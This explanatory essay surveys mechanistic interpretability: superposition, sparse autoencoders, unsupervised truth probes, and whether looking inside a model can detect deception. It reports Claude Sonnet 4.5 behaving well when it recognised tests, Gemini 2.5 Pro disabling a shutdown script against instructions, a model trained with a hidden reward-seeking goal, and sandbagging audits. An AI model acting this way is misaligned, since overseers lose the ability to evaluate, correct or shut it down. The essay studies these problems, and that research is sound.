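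In a later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained Othello models further on a few labelled games. A model that works from the board should then give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and one with no Othello training scored 0.71. Four other network designs improved with Othello training, but all five got worse at telling different boards apart. When the researchers trained models to reconstruct the whole board, the results were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The edits show that the board directions affect which moves Othello-GPT predicts, but models of this kind do not readily use their board representation for a new task.

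### Why rare features can share neurons

Othello-GPT has 512 dimensions at each position and only 64 squares to track. Lin and colleagues worried that a model with so much spare capacity might not be typical. Language models, by contrast, seem to store more facts than they have neurons. Nanda's example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk. A model should have some information about him, but he is irrelevant to at least 99.99% of text, so a neuron reserved for him would almost always be inactive.

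Nanda thinks that models compress information through superposition, which means storing more features than a space has dimensions. For example, fifty neurons might all activate for Yudkowsky, and each might also activate for a different set of a hundred other people. Only Yudkowsky would activate all fifty. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Nanda's example is a neuron that might activate for Yudkowsky, Barack Obama and list variables in Python code. Such neurons are a serious obstacle to reverse engineering, which depends on splitting a network into parts that make sense separately.

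He gives a smaller version with the Eiffel Tower, in which Yudkowsky and the tower have two neurons each and share one. A text about Yudkowsky adds 2 to the Yudkowsky direction, while a text about the tower adds only 1, so later layers can tell the two apart. With just two features this saves nothing, because it takes three neurons, while giving each feature its own neuron would take only two. But 50 neurons form 1,225 pairs, and no two pairs share more than one neuron. If each feature has its own pair, 50 neurons can store 1,225 features, as long as only one is present at a time. If the feature on neurons 1 and 2 occurs together with the feature on neurons 3 and 4, the feature on neurons 1 and 3 also gets a full score of 2, even though it is absent.

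Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If two features occur independently, each with probability *p*, the probability of both is *p*² and the probability of exactly one is 2*p* − 2*p*². (Nanda says 2*p* − *p*² in the interview, but that is the probability of at least one.) For *p* = 0.01, both occur in 0.01% of inputs and exactly one in 1.98%, so the easy case, with one feature, is 198 times as common as the hard case, with both. For *p* = 0.5, it is only twice as common. Real features are not independent, and Nanda admits that his own name and Yudkowsky's are a bad example because they do occur together.

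High-dimensional geometry helps too. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the dimension. Models already need these almost perpendicular directions to fit their vocabulary, typically about 50,000 tokens, into a residual stream of about 1,000 dimensions.

### Triangles and tetrahedra

In 2022 this was mostly a conjecture, and a team at Anthropic set out to find any network that showed superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, used a network so small that Nanda says he would have predicted failure. In the version he describes, the input is a list of 20 features, each usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the 20 numbers into five dimensions with one matrix, expands them back to 20 and sets any negative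 results to zero. It is trained to reproduce its input.

When the features were rare enough, the network stored more of them than it had dimensions, and it often arranged them in regular shapes. Three features might share two dimensions as the corners of an equilateral triangle, or four might share three dimensions as a tetrahedron.

The triangle shows why rarity matters. Its three directions are 120° apart, so each has a dot product of −0.5 with each of the others. If only feature A is present, with value 1, the network reads 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and setting the negative numbers to zero recovers the input exactly. But if A and B are both present with value 1, the network reads 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half their true size. This error happens less often when features are rarer.

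Nanda calls it one of his all-time favourite papers, but he would bet that most of the shapes don't occur in real models and are "too cute by half". He does expect the link between rarity and superposition to carry over to real models. This distinction is sensible because the shapes come from a toy model in which the features are independent and behave alike, whereas the effect of rarity follows from the arithmetic above.

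### The "social security" neurons

The toy network receives features as input, compresses them and then recovers them. Nanda calls this representational superposition. In computational superposition, a network uses shared neurons to compute new features. His example of computational superposition comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study led by Wes Gurnee, whom he was mentoring.

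Many useful units of text are longer than one token, such as "social security" or "blood pressure". At the token "security", the residual stream represents the current and previous tokens as separate directions. A neuron can combine them by adding the two signals, subtracting 1, and outputting 0 if the result is negative. "Social security" gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while "social media" and "national security" both give 0. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seem to do this for common phrases, with each neuron detecting several of them.

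These phrases are ideal for sharing neurons because one token cannot end both "social security" and "blood pressure". The two features are therefore never present at once, which is when sharing would cause problems.

Probes had the same weakness in this study as in the Othello work. A linear probe with access to every neuron can detect "social security" just by adding up the two token directions, and it can do the same for a nonsense pair such as "social lap". Gurnee and colleagues therefore limited their probes to a few neurons, starting with the single best one. Such a probe should succeed only if the model has neurons specialised for the phrase. Nanda says that they should also have compared real phrases with random pairs directly, but that the paper does not include this test.

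Nanda found it "kind of embarrassing" that this was basically the first real case study of superposition in a language model, and he called superposition probably the biggest open problem in the field. He wanted somebody to try deleting a model's memory of "social security" and count how many neurons that takes.

### Sparse autoencoders

If neurons are the wrong units, researchers need a way to find the right directions. The method that soon dominated the field was the sparse autoencoder, which more or less runs the toy model backwards. It takes an activation vector *h*, expands it into a much longer list of numbers *f*, and rebuilds *h* from that list:

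*f* = ReLU(*Ah* + *b*), rebuilt *h* = *Df* + *c*

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts *A*, *b*, *D* and *c* to make the rebuilt vector close to the original. In the standard version, it also penalises the sum of the numbers in *f*, so that nearly all of them are zero for any given input. Each column of *D* is then a candidate feature direction. The directions have no labels, so researchers look at the texts that activate each one most strongly and try to say what those texts have in common.

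The first big success came within weeks of the interview. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and extracted millions of features. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers turned this feature up far enough, the model described itself as the bridge. Like the edits to the Othello model's internal board, this intervention showed that the feature affected the model's output as well as correlating with its input.

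Checking whether an autoencoder has found the features a model uses is harder, since nobody has a list of them. Othello-GPT is useful because the board provides part of that list. A 2024 report, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Only 9/180 Board State Features in OthelloGPT*, found that autoencoders missed most of these features, although linear probes had already read nearly the whole board from the same kind of model.

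In March 2025 Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on a practical task, recognising harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes on the raw activations did better than probes built on autoencoder features, especially on kinds of prompts that were missing from the training data. The team decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders. The result is weaker evidence about exploration, where researchers do not know in advance which features to look for, because in this task they already knew what they wanted to find and had labelled examples of it.

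The method is still widely used in 2026, though it has many known faults. Barez and colleagues devote separate sections of their survey to directions that never activate, duplicated features, features that split into several narrower ones, and autoencoders that learn different features when only the random seed changes. This last fault is a reason to doubt that the directions are already in the model to be found. The survey also covers newer related methods such as transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations.

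Cao and colleagues recently tested how much autoencoders help in detecting illegal Othello moves without labelled examples. They scored each move by how far the model's activations shifted from the previous move. With raw activations, an illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best of eight kinds of autoencoder raised this to about 75%, but only some of the others beat the raw activations.

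## Looking inside a model to check whether it is deceptive

Near the end of the interview, Trazzi asks what question he has forgotten. Nanda replies that he hasn't asked why mechanistic interpretability matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The use Nanda is most hopeful about is auditing systems for deception. In The Inside View's transcript, his argument runs roughly as follows:

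1. Whether a model is aligned depends on the algorithm it runs, not just on its outputs.
2. A capable enough model with other aims has a reason to tell people what they want to hear, because this helps it get what it wants.
3. It can do this in a way that looks exactly like an aligned model.
4. The two models then differ only in their internal algorithms.
5. So at some point the only way to tell them apart will be to look inside.

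This helps only if people who look inside can also recognise the difference, and Nanda doesn't claim to know that they can. He jokes about seeing "the evil neuron" activate and switching it off, then says he doesn't think that will work.

Nanda also suggests that the people who rate a model's answers during training could use interpretability tools to check whether it did the right thing for the right reasons. Researchers could show policymakers and other AI companies a model that looks aligned but isn't. They could also check for situational awareness, which roughly means that a model knows what it is and can tell when people are testing it. Nanda concedes that someone who cared about only one of these uses might not choose ambitious reverse engineering for it.

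He also says that the field "might just completely fail" and that nobody should count on it. He calls theories of change (step-by-step accounts of how research will lead to a good outcome) overrated, and would rather people did good science and assumed that good things would follow, though he had published a list of 20 such theories for interpretability. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critique from the same summer, rejects most of them, arguing that other methods would probably do each job better, especially against deceptive models, which, if true, would make step 5 wrong.

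### Would the two models behave alike?

Step 3 cannot apply to all behaviour, because a deceptive model that acted exactly like an aligned one in every situation would do no harm. The worry is that a deceptive model could behave well whenever people test it and badly otherwise, which requires it to recognise tests.

By 2025 models could do this. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recounts what happened when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but only because the model had become much better at noticing tests and then chose the most ethical action. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. In outline:

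*v* = activations for "you're in a test" − activations for "you are talking to a real user"

steered activations = original activations − α*v*

Here α sets the strength of the change. The direction *v* came from a single pair of prompts. When *v* was subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in roughly 8% of cases.

This supports Nanda's worry, because the behavioural tests had given a misleading result and correcting it required access to the model's internals. But Lindsey's team did not find a deceptive algorithm, and understood little of what was going on inside the model. They used the internals to correct a behavioural test, so the 8% is still a measurement of behaviour, and a rough one. Steering can have side effects, which might account for some of the bad behaviour. It also only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher.

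Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's behaviour, without examining its internals, whether it is being deceptive. Later in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team describes giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and telling it that it would shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. This was an easier case than the one in Nanda's argument because the model's written reasoning made the confusion fairly obvious.

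### A probe for truth without labels

Trazzi asks how Nanda's approach compares with that of Collin Burns, who had been on the podcast the previous December. Nanda describes his own field as "big if true", an attempt at detailed understanding that may be impossible. He counts Burns's method among the low-effort things that it would be embarrassing not to have tried. He says it is "very far from foolproof" but better than nothing, and that it lacks a detailed account of how the probe tracks what it is meant to track.

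In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out what a model knows even when its output is false. An ordinary probe learns from labelled examples, but people cannot label statements whose truth they don't know. Instead of labels, Burns and colleagues used the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

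They take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and give the model two versions of it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". They record the activations for each. From every "Yes" version they subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions, and they do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot succeed just by detecting the last word. A linear probe then turns each set of activations into a probability that the text is true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training looks for the probe with the smallest loss:

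loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could meet that condition by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. If the probe gives 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The final answer is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which is 0.85 here and means "yes".

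Across ten datasets and five models, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The researchers then tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. One model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when asked directly, while the probe on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. One would want this result from a lie detector, but it rests largely on one model, because most of the others were not misled. The loss also does not determine which of the probe's two answers means "true". Burns and colleagues used labels to pick the option with the higher accuracy, though they described a way to choose without them.

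*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the rule of logic does not single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can output *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, the best possible score. This proves only that such probes exist, since training might never find them and a linear probe might not be able to express them.

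The team therefore ran experiments, including some on Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in which Nanda had looked for induction heads. Burns's method normally distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, its accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. They trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting values, and many of these separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

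In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice on whether the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's position only in general terms. On the texts her position applied to, almost half of the probes still learned her opinion.

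The main difficulty in detecting deception is separating a model's own knowledge from the beliefs of a character it is simulating, such as Alice. A model that predicts text has to represent what other people believe as well as what is true, and both follow the same rules of logic. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. This reduces the effect of distractions like "Banana", but it does not separate the model's knowledge from a simulated character's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect that difficulty to persist in more sophisticated methods.

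### Audits of models with planted secrets

A fairer test of inspection is to give a model a secret and see whether investigators who don't know it can find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden goal, which was to do whatever it believed the automated scoring systems that companies use in training would reward. They first taught it about flaws in those systems. Four teams investigated the model without being told the goal, and three found it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda described the audit as one of his favourite successes of the field. One team with access to a sparse autoencoder was so quick that its member in New York had finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work.

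The audit shows that people can find a planted goal, but it doesn't show how much looking inside the model helped them. The successful teams also had the model's training data, and they searched it and ran behavioural tests as well as using the autoencoder. The team that failed could only query the model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied a harder problem, detecting models that sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. One team prepared ten models, some of which sandbagged, and a second team tried to work out which ones but could not do so reliably. Some methods looked useful afterwards, when the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging, but the researchers warn that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked in a blind test. They also give no detection rate. They had only one auditing team, and a team that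 has learned the answers cannot repeat a blind audit.

In both studies, researchers had planted the secrets in the models. A goal that arose by accident during ordinary training might be easier or harder to find, and neither audit can show which.

### Nanda changes his mind

In May 2025 Nanda published an essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, saying that he used to believe the argument from deception but now disagrees with it. He accepts that behavioural tests are unreliable, but he objects that the argument depends on treating their flaws as fatal while assuming that interpretability has no equally deep flaws.

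The flaws he lists are serious. Superposition spreads features across many neurons, and the tools for untangling them leave errors. Nobody has a correct description of a model's internals to check an explanation against. Models seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of odd rules and half-learned behaviors. The worst problem is that it is very hard to show that a model is not deceptive. Finding a deceptive mechanism would be good evidence of deception, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists, because the researchers may have missed it. Nanda asks whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90% of the model or 99.99%.

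One reader replied that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, where any deception would have to be. Another answered that existing explanations cover more like 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of a model they address. The proposal also assumes that the understood part contains nothing unexpected. For example, a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction may carry over information not described by its feature labels. The proposal works in principle, but researchers are nowhere near being able to use it.

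Nanda doubts that current research will produce any highly reliable check, behavioural or internal, on systems far more capable than people, though he says he cannot predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He recommends combining imperfect checks that fail in different ways. If one check misses 20% of dangerous actions and another misses 30%, only 6% get past both when their failures are independent. But adding the second check achieves nothing if it misses everything the first one misses. An internal check can therefore be worth having even when it is less accurate than a behavioural one.

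In July he told 80,000 Hours that "this idea that we could fully understand the model hasn't really panned out". Rob Wiblin, the host, introduced the episode by calling the most ambitious vision "probably dead". Nanda, whose own summary is milder, still thinks it was right to find out how far the ambition could go, and says he has moved from expecting a low chance of an incredibly big deal to expecting a high chance of a "medium big deal".

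He also called himself "a big convert to probes", which take little enough computation to run every time someone uses a model. When Wiblin mentioned that a probe had detected harmful intentions 99.9% of the time, Nanda said this was technically true but less impressive than it sounded. The probe detected harmful requests from users. It worked even when the model went along with the request, because the activations still represented the request as harmful. This helps prevent misuse, but it isn't evidence that a probe can detect a model's own plans. Nanda added that few people had yet had the chance to try to defeat such probes, so their accuracy in real use was unknown.

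### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main aim and adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability. A project now starts with a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. The researchers then choose a proxy task that they can measure on current models and that should track progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the chain of thought, and develop new ones only if those fail.

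Sonnet 4.5 is their leading example. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda (2025) pointed out that years of ambitious work had contributed little to that result, and that subtracting one vector had been enough. Sparse autoencoders did no better, though he still thinks they are good for suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what to look for.

The team recognises that a proxy can be misleading. A lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now" could score very well and still miss strategic deception. This is a particular problem because researchers have few natural examples of it to test a detector on.

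In 2023 Nanda dismissed theories of change and recommended good science for its own sake, but in the 2025 talk, research begins with a theory of change. One reader of the announcement objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had tried. The team answered that this may be true and that some researchers should work without a theory of change, but that too many already do because they enjoy it.

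### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older programme within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares behavioural testing to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and the overall picture may be wrong. He compares understanding the mechanism to using a proper debugger, which can expose several false assumptions at once. Understanding the mechanism would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as in Nanda's original argument.

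Gao's other reason is that a safety method may stop working without warning when models change if nobody knows why it works. Researchers who understand why it works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

He also says that ambitious work has produced measurable results. In 2022 researchers traced how a small language model picks the right name to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The two results are not directly comparable, because his team trained new models designed to have few connections, while the 2022 work explained an existing one. Gao admits this, and says that every method still scores exactly zero on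 the strictest available measures of understanding. He thinks a realistic next aim is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

A supporter added what may be the best argument for persisting. If developers use a probe's warnings to decide how to train a model, training may produce a model that still misbehaves but no longer triggers the probe. Every method that relies on a simple signal has this weakness. Researchers who understood the cause of the misbehaviour could correct it directly.

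The most detailed reply to Gao questions whether full understanding is a coherent goal. Models absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. A person might still answer one question at a time, but to be certain of an answer they would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes it. If the aim is only better evidence than before, the critic says, it is hard to see how it differs from the pragmatic aim. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* similarly argues that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte of numbers briefly enough for anyone to grasp. Reverse engineering the modular addition network does not overcome this objection, because that network had one layer and a single task with a short mathematical description.

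The disagreement about what to fund is smaller than this suggests. Gao's critic wants ambitious projects to continue because they may produce new tools and apply better to future systems, and Google DeepMind's team calls these projects one bet among several. In their survey, Barez and colleagues treat the two programmes as separate research orientations, each with its own trade-offs. They say it is an open problem when mechanistic understanding is necessary, and warn that a partial or mistaken explanation could give developers false confidence in an unsafe model.
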